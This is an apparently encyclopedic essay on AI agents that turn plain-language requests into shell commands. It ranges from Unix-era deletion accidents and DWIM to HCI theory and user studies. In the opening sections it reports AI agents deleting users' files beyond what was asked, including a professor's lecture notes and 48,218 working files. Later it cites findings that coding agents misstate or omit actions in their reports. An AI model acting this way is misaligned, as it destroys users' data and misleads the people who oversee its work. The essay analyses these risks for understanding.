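# Plain-Language Command Interfaces and Destructive Operations: When User, Language Model and Machine Disagree

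## How a plain-language request becomes a change to the machine

A plain-language command interface is software that lets a person type a request to a computer in ordinary language. A language model, which is an AI system, reads the request and writes the commands that carry it out. The result is usually what the person had in mind, but sometimes the commands delete files the person did not mean to lose.

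Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, from November 2026, describes one such loss. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to renumber pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. The files were later restored from Dropbox, which keeps copies of users' files on remote servers. A person who asks for new page numbers is not asking for a deletion, so the deletion must have been introduced somewhere between the request and the change to the disk.

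Dropbox served Baude as a backup, a copy stored where the deletion did not destroy it. Without one, he would have suffered a destructive operation in the full sense: a command that deletes or overwrites data and that ordinary means cannot reverse. (A synchronised folder is a weaker backup than it looks. The service copies deletions as well as edits, and it keeps deleted files only for a limited time.)

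### Who types these requests

The best-known plain-language command interfaces are now agents. An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and decides the next step by itself. Codex, OpenAI's agent, came out in April 2025 as a tool for software developers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 5 million people used it every week, and that about a fifth of them were knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as the developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) also found the fastest growth outside software development. OpenAI says the number of non-developers with individual accounts has grown 137-fold since August 2025, though so large a multiple mostly reflects how few there were at the start.

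The newest figure, from September 2026, is more than 35 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined, reported in Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news item on OpenAI's developer day. All these numbers come from OpenAI and are counts of users, not deletions. Many of those users want a report or a spreadsheet and may never ask an agent to delete anything.

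The risk to a user depends on whether they could have written the command, or can at least predict its effect by reading it. A user who can do neither is a non-expert. Job titles are a poor guide to this, because some lawyers know how to use a command line, and some developers can read a delete command correctly without knowing that a folder it names is a link to another location.

### From the sentence to the disk

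*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer interface of this kind and uses the seemingly self-explanatory request "Delete all log files in the /logs directory." A log file is a program's record of its own activity. The text /logs is a path, the address of a file or folder, and the opening slash means the address starts from the top of the file system.

The language model always receives other information along with that sentence. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex includes: a description of what the agent may touch and when it should ask, any standing instructions the user has saved, the current folder, and the name of the user's shell. A shell is the program that takes typed commands and starts other programs to carry them out; Bash is the usual one on Linux. This information gives the language model a few facts about the machine, but not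 the contents of /logs or whether a backup exists.

The language model then has to interpret the request by choosing a meaning for "log files" and for "in", and its training supplies a likely one. People often leave more unspecified than they notice. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 of the 224 requests in an established test set, each paired with a Bash command, described an impossible task or did not give enough information to carry it out. Researchers had picked the requests in that set by hand, so there is little reason to expect better ones from someone typing in a hurry.

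The agent may then inspect the machine. OpenAI explains that a language model can only propose shell commands, so other software has to run them and return the output. In Codex, that software adds the output to the text the model has already received and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model writes a message to the user instead of another command. Anthropic describes the same cycle in its agent, Claude Code, as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. How much context the agent gathers depends on the model's choices at each step.

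Inspection can also mislead. Suppose /logs contains 50 files: 12 visible files ending in `.log`, 3 hidden ones, 5 compressed ones ending in `.log.gz`, and 30 more visible `.log` files in a subfolder. On Linux, a file is hidden if its name begins with a dot, as in `.system.log`, and ordinary listings leave it out. The standard listing command, `ls /logs`, therefore prints 18 names: 12 logs, 5 compressed files and the subfolder. An agent that runs only this command gets the names of 17 of the 50 files.

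The language model then writes a command, which the user may or may not see. Early tools of this kind let the user accept, reject or edit the proposed command, as Westenfelder and colleagues describe. Agents can do something similar with an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one command before it runs, but this is no longer always the default. In recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, an automatic classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky, without asking the user. A manual setting still asks before every file edit and shell command, while another setting lets the agent edit files and run common file commands such as `mv` without asking. `mv` moves or renames a file, and in its ordinary form it also replaces any file that already has the new name.

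When a command runs, the operating system checks permissions, the rules on which account may read or change which files, but nothing at this stage judges what the user intended. An agent running under the user's account generally has the user's permissions, and Anthropic states that Claude Code can run any command the user could. Some products add a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach, but it may not cover every tool. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies to the agent's built-in shell tool but not to tools the user has connected from elsewhere.

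The standard delete command, `rm`, does not move files to a recycle bin. Claude Code has an undo function that restores snapshots of files the agent changed with its editing tools, but it does not track changes made by shell commands, including `rm`. A user who has recovered an edited document this way could easily assume that a deleted file can be recovered too. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control, software that stores successive versions of files, for anything permanent.

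After the command runs, the agent reads its output. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so empty output indicates that the command met no error, but not whether it deleted the right files.

The last step is the report to the user. Every turn in Codex ends with a message, and Bolin's example is a plain statement that the agent has added the file the user asked for. The language model writes this message too, from whatever the conversation contains, so "I deleted the log files" could naturally follow any of several quite different deletions. Gyawali and colleagues argue that plain language makes commands easier to produce but their effects harder to inspect and reverse, because the user is further removed from the logic that ran. If a script leaves files in some distant folder, the person who wrote it may come across them while debugging, but someone who only asked for the result may not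 find them until much later.

### Four pictures of one folder

At every step there are four accounts of the folder in play, and nothing forces them to agree.

The user has a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the system is built, what state it is in and what an action will do. If someone has only used a desktop, their model may include a recycle bin but no hidden files.

The language model's picture of the machine comes partly from training, which taught it what log folders are usually like, and partly from the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. That text can go out of date, so Claude Code inserts a note when a file the agent read earlier has since changed on disk. When a conversation outgrows the window, both Codex and Claude Code replace it with a condensed version, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation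 may be lost. An instruction such as "Leave the compressed ones alone", typed two hours before the deletion, could be lost this way.

The screen shows a third account, which people tend to treat as the machine itself. This account is the output of a program and lacks whatever that program omits. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that after an agent deleted 48,218 of a software developer's working files in September 2026, the version-control program Git could still list thousands of file names whose contents no longer existed.

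The last element is the machine state, meaning the files, links, databases, backups and permissions that actually exist at that moment. It alone determines what a command destroys. A state mismatch is a difference between the machine state and what the user or the language model takes it to be. Both can have the same mismatch. If both rely on the 18-line listing of /logs, they will agree with each other but miss the 33 files that the listing leaves out. An approval prompt does not help much in this case, because it lets the user compare a line of code with their own mental model but not with the folder's actual contents.

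### One request, three commands

Gyawali and colleagues ask of their example whether files in subfolders should be deleted too, what makes a file a "log file", and what should happen to hidden files. Each command below handles these points differently. The counts are for the 50-file folder above, using Bash with its default settings.

| Command | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| `rm /logs/*.log` | 12 files: the visible logs | 38 files: 3 hidden, 5 compressed, 30 in the subfolder |
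| `find /logs -type f -name '*.log' -delete` | 45 files: 12 visible, 3 hidden, 30 in the subfolder | 5 compressed files |
| `rm -rf /logs/*` | 47 files: 12 visible, 5 compressed, 30 in the subfolder, and the subfolder itself | 3 hidden files |

The asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any run of characters, and most of the difference comes from which program interprets it. In the first command, the shell interprets it before `rm` starts. The shell looks in /logs, collects the names that end in `.log`, and passes `rm` a list of twelve. By convention, the shell's wildcard skips names that begin with a dot. It also does not look inside subfolders or match names that end in `.log.gz`.

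In the second command, the quotation marks stop the shell from expanding the asterisk, so `find` receives the pattern and applies its own matching rules. It searches every folder below the starting point, and its wildcard does match a leading dot. The deleted files therefore include the three hidden logs and the thirty in the subfolder.

The third command uses the shell's wildcard again, this time with no ending attached, so it matches every visible name in /logs, including the subfolder. The r option makes `rm` delete folders and everything inside them, and the f option stops it from asking for confirmation. The hidden files are left because the wildcard doesn't match them. If the agent then checks with `ls /logs`, the listing is empty even though three hidden log files are still there.

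All three commands are defensible readings of the request. The first fits if "in the /logs directory" means directly inside it and a log file is one whose name ends in `.log`. The second fits if "all" includes subfolders and hidden files, and a compressed file counts as an archive rather than a log. The third fits if anything in a folder called /logs counts as a log, compressed or not. It is the loosest of the three because it removes files regardless of type, so it would delete a stray spreadsheet along with the logs. It also leaves hidden logs behind, even though they count as logs under this reading.

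The scope of a command, meaning the set of things it will affect, is hard to judge from how the command looks. `rm -rf` is known to be dangerous, yet here it leaves in place the files that the more careful-looking `find` command deletes. The totals don't help much either, because forty-five and forty-seven are close even though the two commands differ on eight files.

To choose between them, a non-expert would need to know how two programs treat the same asterisk, and that the folder contains hidden files and a subfolder. They would also need to know that on many systems the compressed files are older logs, which the machine compresses to save space. Deleting these logs makes sense if the disk is full, but not if someone has to reconstruct what happened last month. A language model can supply the rules about asterisks, and an agent can list everything in the folder if it runs the right command,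 but neither has access to the user's reason for the deletion unless the user has typed it. Bolin notes that the message ending a turn may be a question for the user, so an agent can stop and ask whether to include the subfolder and the compressed files. To answer, the user still has to know whether those files are worth keeping.

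## Why theory expects plain language to hide errors

Someone who wants to delete old log files has to get the machine to do it, then find out whether it deleted the right ones. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, described these tasks as crossing two gulfs. The gulf of execution is the distance between what the person wants and the actions the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system did and what the person can tell it did. Crossing either gulf takes mental work. A designer can do some of it in advance, and the user has to do the rest.

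Their example of the second gulf is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the gauge shows only the current level. The operator can work out the rate, but only by watching the gauge and remembering earlier readings. A dial showing the rate would make this unnecessary. A folder listing after a deletion is like the level gauge, because it shows only the files that are left and the user has to remember what else was there.

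The case against plain language starts from these two gulfs. With typed commands, users cross the first gulf by learning how the commands work, for instance that the shell's asterisk skips hidden files, and that knowledge later helps them judge what a command did. With a plain-language command interface, the language model crosses the first gulf for them. This narrows the first gulf but can widen the second, because users who no longer need the knowledge acquire less of it and are less able to check the result. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues that this is already happening with coding agents, which leave people with programs they did not write and cannot easily evaluate.

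Long before language models, Hutchins and colleagues had a related worry about any interface that works like a conversation. They called it an "intermediary to a hidden world" because the user deals only with descriptions of things. They contrasted it with direct manipulation, in which the user acts on a visible object, for example by dragging a file's icon into a folder, and sees it move.

### How well each step holds

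Plain language narrows the gulf of execution but doesn't close it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam et al., 2023) divides what remains into three gaps, none of them about syntax: knowing what the language model can do, knowing how to say what is needed, and knowing what to expect and how to evaluate it. In the /logs example, the user has to realise that "log files" might include compressed archives before they can say anything about them. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) separates specifying a result from controlling the process that produces it. An agent usually takes over the process, including choices such as whether to use `rm` or `find` in /logs.

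The narrowing is still large enough to change who runs commands. People who didn't know the commands couldn't use a command line, which was a nuisance but also an accidental safeguard. Even if existing users forgot nothing, the average person running a delete command would know less about it than before.

Experiments support the next step, that users learn less, though they tested programming rather than managing files. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and those who had delegated to it scored lowest. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 22 of 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, against 14 of 29 who had used it.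 At a later test, 12 of those 29 could not recall any line. The students without AI had also worked longer, 24 minutes on average against 16, which may explain part of the difference. That hardly weakens the argument, since people use agents largely to save time.

Not everyone learns less, however. According to *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), some novices use generated code to help them understand, while others come to depend on it. Some agent users presumably read the commands, but a law professor who wants his pages renumbered has little reason to.

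People who have learned less may also be worse at checking. In an experiment reported in *Knowledge Markers* (2026), novices had to find and fix a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which two operations run, after any AI support was removed. Of those who had never had AI, 18 of 26 succeeded, compared with 6 of 26 who had used it freely and 16 of 26 who could use it only when they could explain their intentions. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from how people use AI rather than from using it at all. The gap may be smaller for noticing that a delete command covers too much, which is much easier than fixing a race condition.

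The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that someone who knows the commands can judge their effects. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) describes Don, who copies two files into what he believes is a folder called "public". The folder doesn't exist, so the system saves the first file under that name and then overwrites it with the second. Don knew the command and typed it correctly, but he was wrong about the state of the machine, and knowing more syntax would not have corrected that. Brennan adds that users who have made this mistake soon learn to list a folder's contents after copying or deleting. Someone whose agent does the copying has fewer chances to learn that habit, which may be a greater loss than not knowing the commands.

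### What the user sees of the design

A user who can't check a command by reading it has to rely on a general idea of how the system works. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) distinguishes the designer's conceptual model of the system, the user's mental model of it, and the system image, which is everything the user encounters, including displays, error messages and manuals. The user builds the mental model from the system image, without access to the designer's model. Norman also cites laboratory experiments on how mental models help people learn to use a device.

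Norman's own refrigerator shows the effect of a poor system image. It had two dials, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", the two things he wanted to control. But turning either dial affected both compartments, and Norman suspected that the machine had only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat. The temperature took 24 hours to settle, so trial and error was nearly useless. The labels were in the user's terms, so they hid how the machine worked. A request such as "clean up the logs" has the same weakness, since it names the user's goal but leaves out wildcards and subfolders.

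Norman thought a good system image was easiest to achieve for a specialised tool such as a spreadsheet, which matches how an accountant already thinks. For a general-purpose operating system, he thought it "perhaps undoable". An agent that runs shell commands adds a second general-purpose system on top of the first. The language model also writes much of what users see during the session, so the designers cannot review the system image in advance as they would a manual or a menu.

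### Why a fluent reply is weak evidence

People have a well-practised way of checking whether someone has understood them, but it works badly here. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as what two people mutually know, believe and assume, and grounding as the process of adding to it. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, until both believe that the understanding is good enough for their current purposes. People normally look for positive evidence, not just an absence of complaints. This evidence can be an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next remark that makes sense only if the last one was understood.

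When it matters which object someone means, people take more care. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, an expert helps a novice assemble a pump. The expert says to take the spout, adds that it is the little one that looks like the end of an oil can, and waits for an "okay" before saying where to put it. Two people in the same room can also point at the object.

A sensible reply from a person is good evidence of understanding because it is hard to produce without it. A language model's reply is weaker evidence because the model can produce a sensible reply to almost anything. If a user asks an agent to delete the old logs and it answers "I'll remove the old log files from /logs", the reply acknowledges the request and follows naturally from it, but the two have not established which files are old. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and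 Lindley, 2026) makes the general point that repeating a partner's words can look like grounding even when the partners share no plan or goal. Brennan reserves the term "common ground" for humans, arguing that only they can be mutually aware of sharing knowledge.

Logs of real conversations give this some support. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found that users sought or offered clarification in 6% of their turns and chatbots in only 2%. People playing the assistant in another dataset also did so in about 2% of turns, though on different tasks, so the chatbots' rate may not be unusually low. The chatbots stood out more clearly by acknowledging requests too readily, which gave what Shaikh and colleagues call a false sense of understanding. Also, 45% of their turns contained more than the user had reasonably asked for, against 5% for the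 human assistants. This excess is tiresome in an answer but more serious in an agent, which may delete something. These were older chatbots that mostly answered questions, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

Error messages don't reveal every misunderstanding. Brennan imagines a speech system that misrecognises "Read email messages" as "Delete email messages". Both are valid commands, so the system reports no error, and only the user can recognise that anything is wrong. She therefore wanted systems to state their interpretation before any risky action, even when nothing appeared to have failed.

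### What a capable agent can do about it

There is also a good case for using language, and some of it comes from the same authors. Hutchins and colleagues conceded that "there is great power in descriptions". A script handles a repetitive job better than a hundred mouse movements, and direct manipulation has trouble representing a whole class of objects. Brennan lists negation and commands over sets among the advantages of language. "Delete the logs from before June, except the ones about payments" takes a few seconds to say, while doing the same by hand gives the user many chances to click on the wrong file. Norman worried that powerful automation would turn users into passive observers, but he also thought that a system with too little power leaves them too much to work out.

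An agent is also much less likely than a novice to make a typing slip, such as the stray space that turns `rm *.log` into `rm * .log`, which deletes every visible file in the current folder. It can explain any command the user asks about and inspect the machine before acting. *BASIS* (2026) studies requests that rest on a user's false belief about the current state of a task, and an agent that looked first could catch some of these. In Brennan's example, it could have told Don that there was no folder called "public".

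Inspection can also narrow the gulf of evaluation. An agent could report that a command would remove 45 files, three of them hidden, and leave five compressed archives. Like the dial showing the rate, this report would give the answer in the terms the user cares about, but it would have to be true. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) cites research, including a study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, that found misstated or omitted actions in coding agents' accounts of their own work.

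Asking the user questions, which seems the most obvious remedy, may also make the user check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half received an answer immediately, and the others first answered two questions about their preferences. For every participant, two of the three answers broke a requirement stated in the task. The people who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They accepted a fault more often when it concerned something a question had covered. If this carries over to commands, an agent that asks about the compressed logs could make the user less likely to check what it then does with them. However, the participants had no data to lose,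 and because the experimenters planted the errors, the study cannot show how many errors good questions would have prevented.

### Three chances multiplied

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The case for the agent is mostly that it will write fewer wrong commands, and the case against is mostly that people will catch fewer of the wrong ones. A simple decomposition keeps these apart:

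**chance of lasting loss = chance of a wrong destructive command × chance it is not stopped, given that it is wrong × chance the data cannot be recovered, given that it ran**

"Destructive" here must include commands whose damage can be undone, because the last factor determines whether the loss is permanent. A command is wrong if it would destroy something the user wanted to keep, whether the user or the language model misunderstood.

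As an invented example, suppose that 1 request in 1,000 leads to a wrong destructive command, that 90% of those commands run, and that 20% of those that run cause permanent data loss. The chance of permanent loss is then 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.00018 per request, or 1.8 losses per 10,000 requests. Someone who made 1,000 independent requests would have about a 16% chance of at least one permanent loss.

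An equally imaginary experienced user who types their own commands gets 1 in 500 wrong but notices half of those mistakes in time. With the same backups, their rate is 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2 per 10,000, so the agent is slightly safer even though its user misses nine errors out of ten. If the experienced user noticed 60% of their mistakes instead, their rate would fall to 1.6 per 10,000 and the agent would be slightly more dangerous. Theory gives good reasons to expect plain language to increase the share of errors that users miss, but we can't tell from theory whether it reduces the number of errors enough to make up for that.

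Evidence on the first factor comes mainly from tests that give a language model tasks on a machine whose true state the experimenters know. The requests need to be as vague and as often mistaken as real ones, or the test will underestimate the factor. Incident reports can show how a wrong command came about but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the requests that went well.

The most direct evidence on the second factor comes from experiments that show people wrong commands and count how many they refuse. Aviation research on how pilots monitor automated systems is also relevant, as are tests of sandboxes and automatic classifiers, which can stop a command that the user would have approved.

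Incident reports are more useful for estimating the third factor because they often record whether the data was recovered, as Baude's was from Dropbox. They probably make recovery look rarer than it is, because quick recoveries are seldom reported. Trials of restoring data from backups would be better evidence. The third factor is also the easiest to reduce without anyone understanding the command. In the first example, reducing it from 20% to 2% would cut lasting losses tenfold.

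## Accidents with earlier command interfaces

People lost files to misunderstood commands long before language models wrote commands, and some published angry accounts. Like other incident reports, these accounts cannot show how often such accidents happen, but they are good evidence of how they happen, because the author often gives the exact command.

The best-known complaint is *The truth about Unix* (Norman, 1981), about the operating system whose commands, including `rm`, Linux later adopted. Norman, a psychologist, admired Unix's internal design but thought its user interface was a disaster for casual users. He had used computers heavily for 20 years and had still copied an old file over a new one, transferred a file into itself until the system collapsed, and emptied a directory (a folder) by typing an extra space.

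### One extra space

In Norman's example of the last accident, a space before the asterisk turns `rm paper*`, which removes every file whose name starts with "paper", into `rm paper *`. Suppose the folder holds four files, `paper.1` to `paper.4`, and 20 other visible files. The shell splits a command at the spaces before it looks for matching names, so it treats `paper*` as one pattern and replaces it with the four matching names. When the space is added, the shell treats `paper` and `*` as separate items. It leaves `paper` unchanged because the word contains no wildcard, and it replaces `*` with the names of all 24 visible files, so the command is now an instruction to delete a file called `paper` and every visible file in the folder.

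No file in this folder is named exactly "paper", so `rm` prints an error about that name and deletes the other 24 files. The user sees only a message that a file doesn't exist, and could easily take it to mean that nothing happened.

Norman asked why there was no check against this. Part of the answer is that `rm` receives only the shell's list of names, the same list it would receive if the user had typed every name. A check for a stray asterisk therefore has to be in the shell. Zsh, now the default shell on Macs, asks for confirmation before running `rm` with an asterisk on its own. Norman altered his copy of `rm` so that it moved files into a directory named "deleted" and erased them only when he logged off.

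If a language model writes a pattern that is too broad, `rm` receives the result in the same form as any other, with no indication of what anyone intended.

### Silence, and a misleading "yes"

Some of Norman's other examples don't depend on a typing slip. A program called `dsw` helped users delete files whose names were hard to type. It went through the directory one file at a time and asked for a yes or no, where "yes" meant delete. Norman imagined a user who comes to an important file, thinks "yes, I'd better keep that one", types yes and destroys it. The program displayed no reminder of what each answer did. This was an early approval prompt, and it could fail even when the user paid attention to every file. Dennis Ritchie, one of the designers of Unix, took the criticism with good humour. Writing as dmr (1981) in *On the etymology of dsw*, he said that if he were to do Unix again, he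 would fix "the stupid dsw manual page".

The standard text editor, `ed`, displayed nothing when a user entered or left append mode, in which everything typed went into the document. Typing `a` started the mode, and typing a full stop alone on a line ended it. Users who forgot which mode they were in typed commands into their documents. This is a mode error, in which a user takes an action that would be right in one state of the system while the system is in another. Quitting was worse, because `ed` closed at once and discarded any unsaved work.

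Norman traced much of this to the fact that Unix usually printed nothing when a command succeeded. Users had to remember what state the system was in, and if something distracted them they could lose their place, and perhaps a file. He argued that people who get no explicit mental model from the designers will invent one, and that it will probably be wrong. He also thought they would expect more intelligence from the system than it had. An agent that replies in fluent sentences encourages that expectation much more than the bare prompt of 1981 did.

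### The replies

The replies started before the article was in print. Norman had left his draft in an open file and asked for comments. Someone posted it to a network discussion group under a false address, and Norman found out from readers.

The most substantial reply came from Nowicki (1981), a programmer with a Xerox address, who argued in *Misunderstanding about Unix* that every layer of a system presents a user interface to the layer above. The designers of Unix had kept the bottom layer simple and powerful so that others could build friendlier ones on top. Two Stanford students had already built a command interpreter with built-in help, backup versions of files, and separate commands to delete, undelete and permanently expunge a file. In Nowicki's view, Norman's complaint was really about people using Unix at the wrong level, and Norman's altered `rm` showed how easily a user could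 add a better interface.

Nowicki was right that the fault isn't necessarily in `rm`. But he conceded that the level suited to a systems programmer was wrong for casual users, and he thought it a shame that so many of them had to make the system more humane themselves. Someone who doesn't know that deletion is permanent has no reason to install a replacement for `rm`. A plain-language command interface is also a friendlier layer on top of the old commands, and his argument suggests that it should make commands easier to enter and deletions easier to reverse. The Stanford interpreter did both, but an agent that writes an ordinary `rm` command only makes the command easier to enter.

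Other readers disputed the facts. A Berkeley programmer called Mark pointed out that Norman had compared an old edition of Unix with a newer Berkeley version, and had credited Berkeley with improvements made at Bell Labs, including the removal of `dsw`. Some of the examples were therefore out of date when they were published, but the extra space still has the same effect in Bash today.

*Datamation*, a computing magazine, printed Norman's article in November 1981 with a rebuttal by Mike Lesk, according to gwyn (1981), in *Important article about UNIX*. Lesk worked at Bell Labs, where Unix originated. Cole (2020), in *A Paper by dmr in 1984*, recalls Lesk describing newcomers to computing who accepted Unix as it was. Cole agrees, and thinks that Unix mainly seemed strange to people who had learned another system first. That is a fair answer to the complaints about odd command names, which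 took up much of Norman's article, but it doesn't address the deletions, because a newcomer who finds `rm` natural would still lose the same 24 files.

In *Reply to UNIX Objections*, Ned Horvath, who posted as ech (1982), raised the best objection to the article as evidence. He worked with experimental psychologists and wanted measurements from real experiments instead of what he called broadsides. Norman had asked colleagues for their pet complaints, so it is unsurprising that he received plenty. The closest thing to a rate in the exchange came from a user at Stanford's AI laboratory, whose password file disappeared about once a month when several people tried to update it together, but that was a software fault on one machine. Horvath also asked what the critics wanted, "short of the telepathic natural language computer", and although users can now give commands in natural language, computers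 still cannot detect intentions that users leave unstated.

### Software that guessed and then acted

In the Unix accidents, the machine did exactly what the user typed, whereas Warren Teitelman wanted a computer that would do what the user meant. His 2008 memoir, *History of Interlisp*, traces the idea to an error message he received in 1960 for misspelling the word DIMENSION. He thought that a computer able to identify the misspelling should have corrected it and carried on. Ten years later he added a feature called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", to a version of the programming language Lisp.

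DWIM ran when Lisp encountered an unrecognised name. It compared the name with a list of likely words and measured how much each one differed, allowing for common typing errors such as doubled or swapped letters. If one word was close enough, DWIM corrected the name, printed a message and continued. If the match was less close, it asked the user first. Users could leave a job running and return to find it finished, with several errors corrected.

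*Automatic Error Correction*, the Lisp manual's chapter on DWIM, describes a cautious setting that asked before altering a user's program. If nobody answered within a set time, DWIM usually went ahead. For most errors in commands typed for immediate use, it didn't ask. According to the manual, a wrong guess did no harm because the error would have interrupted the user anyway and the user could undo the correction. According to a footnote, a mistaken correction might still start something destructive and lose information before the user could interrupt it, though this had not happened yet.

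Teitelman later added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto, and it apparently caused an accident. According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, as reproduced in FOLDOC's *DWIM*, a programmer there typed `delete *$` to free some disk space. The text editor at PARC named backup files by adding a dollar sign to the original name, so he meant "delete all the backup files". There were none. DWIM reported that it had found no match for `*$` and was assuming he meant `delete *`, then began to delete every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen.

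The programmer had typed the right command, although people often remember the incident as the correction of a typing mistake. His only mistake was thinking there were backup files to delete, which was harmless because the command would have deleted nothing. The software treated this correct result as an error and looked for a command that would produce a different one. It removed a single character, which changed the scope from no files to all of them.

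This makes the PARC incident the closest early parallel to an agent's mistakes. The extra space in `rm paper *` was in the user's own command, where a careful reader could have seen it. At PARC, the destructive command came from software that guessed what the user wanted and acted on the guess. An agent does the same when its command finds nothing and it tries a broader one. A language model has far more information to use than DWIM did, and would probably recognise that a folder may contain no backup files. It can also generate many more alternatives than a spelling corrector can.

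The incident is not well attested. The Jargon File gives neither a date nor the victim's name, and an older *DWIM* entry in the same glossary doesn't include the story. The manual's footnote is weak evidence for or against it. The *DWIM* chapter of a later edition, the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, still states that no such incident had occurred, but that sentence may have been copied from an earlier one. It also concerns the Lisp feature, while the story is about the command interpreter. The footnote does confirm that the designers saw how such an accident could happen.

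Retellings have also changed the details. In *A story about the history of IT I can't trace*, an internet forum thread, someone remembers the incident as happening on Unix and deleting everything in the user's home directory. Another member pointed him back to the Jargon File. His retelling kept the mechanism almost intact but changed the system and the size of the loss. The story is a reasonable illustration of how guessing can go wrong, but not a reliable record of the damage.

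*V9 shell* (Corderoy, 2020) quotes Doug McIlroy, who managed the Bell Labs group that created Unix, as saying that "silent correction is a terrible idea". It also quotes another programmer's example, in which a user asks to move to one folder, the shell corrects the name to a different one, and the user then types a command that deletes everything in the current folder. The user intended the deletion, but it happens in the wrong folder. DWIM at PARC announced its assumption but didn't wait for an answer, so the programmer had to read the message and react while files were already being deleted.

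### One trash can for several disks

Graphical interfaces removed the risk of a stray space, but they could also mislead users about scope. *The Anti-Mac Interface* (Gentner and Nielsen, 1996) describes a problem with the trash can on the Apple Macintosh. Users deleted a file by dragging it to a picture of a trash can, and could take it out again until they emptied the trash. The system kept a separate trash container for each disk, but showed a single can with their combined contents so as not to confuse users with several cans.

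A user who deletes files from a floppy disk doesn't get the space back until they empty the trash. But emptying it also erases the files they have thrown away on the hard disk, which may have plenty of space. The picture of a single can doesn't show that the deleted files are on separate disks, or that a user might want to erase only those on one disk. The designers had simplified the picture to make it friendly, which created the state mismatch.

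The problem could be worse in the article's second example. If a floppy disk was too full for a new file, the Macintosh displayed a message saying how much to throw away. A user who did so and tried again got a second message, saying that there still wasn't enough room and offering to empty the trash. The wording of this prompt suggests a smaller scope than the action has. Because the shortage is on the floppy disk, the user would naturally say yes, but that would also erase anything in the hard disk's trash that they had meant to retrieve. Gentner and Nielsen don't report anyone losing a file this way, and the damage would be limited to files the user had already discarded once.

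They called themselves devoted fans of the Macintosh and, rather than return to typed commands, wanted to give it more language, so that people could refer to things they couldn't see, such as all files more than a week old. They also wanted agents to take over dull or difficult jobs. They argued that an experienced employee doesn't report every step to a supervisor, and that for such an employee "no news is good news". Norman had used the same phrase 15 years earlier to sum up what was wrong with Unix. Both positions make sense, because a supervisor can accept silence from an employee who has earned trust and will report problems, whereas `rm` prints nothing after a successful deletion, even if the deletion was a mistake.

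### A consultant that only gave advice

In the 1980s Robert Wilensky, David Chin and colleagues at Berkeley built a more cautious plain-language system, a research prototype called the UNIX Consultant. It answered questions typed in English, such as how to delete a file, by naming the command and giving an example, but it did not run the commands it recommended.

Chin worked on making the consultant do more than repeat the manual. The system estimated how much a user already knew and adjusted its explanations accordingly. It also looked for false beliefs behind a question. For instance, a user who assumed that `rn` renames files needed to be told that it reads network news, because a literal answer about its options would have been useless. The consultant could also volunteer information and refuse requests it classified as unethical.

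Harmful advice can also follow from an innocent request. If a user needs more disk space, `rm *` can free it, but by deleting files the user wants to keep. The group therefore worked on how a planner could detect that a plan would achieve one of the user's goals by defeating another. DWIM had no comparable test, since it chose corrections mainly by their similarity to what the user had typed.

The user still had to type the command and decide whether it suited the folder. This gave people a chance to learn the command and reconsider before pressing Enter, but the old accidents could still happen. A consultant could correctly explain that `rm paper*` deletes every file whose name begins with "paper", but the user had to know whether the folder also contained a file called `paperwork` and avoid typing a space before the asterisk.

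## Laboratory experiments on command languages and mental models

An experiment can test whether commands in plainer English, or a better understanding of the shell, would help users avoid losing files, because it can change one of these and keep everything else the same. Accounts of lost files can't show whether either change would have helped. When Ned Horvath asked for measurements instead of polemics in 1982, psychologists had already published a few. Most concerned text editors, which were then the main way many people used a computer.

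### English phrases and natural names

In *The natural language of interactive systems*, Ledgard and colleagues (1980) tested whether commands are easier to use when they consist of everyday words and proper English phrases. They took a commercial text editor with terse symbolic commands and made a second version with the same functions but English commands. Embley and Nagy describe the experiment in their 1981 survey, *Behavioral Aspects of Text Editors*. The 24 paid participants were eight beginners, eight people with some experience and eight experts. Each person used both versions, and half of each group started with the symbolic one.

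| Group | Corrections completed: English | Corrections completed: symbolic | Invalid commands: English | Invalid commands: symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 42% | 28% | 11% | 19% |
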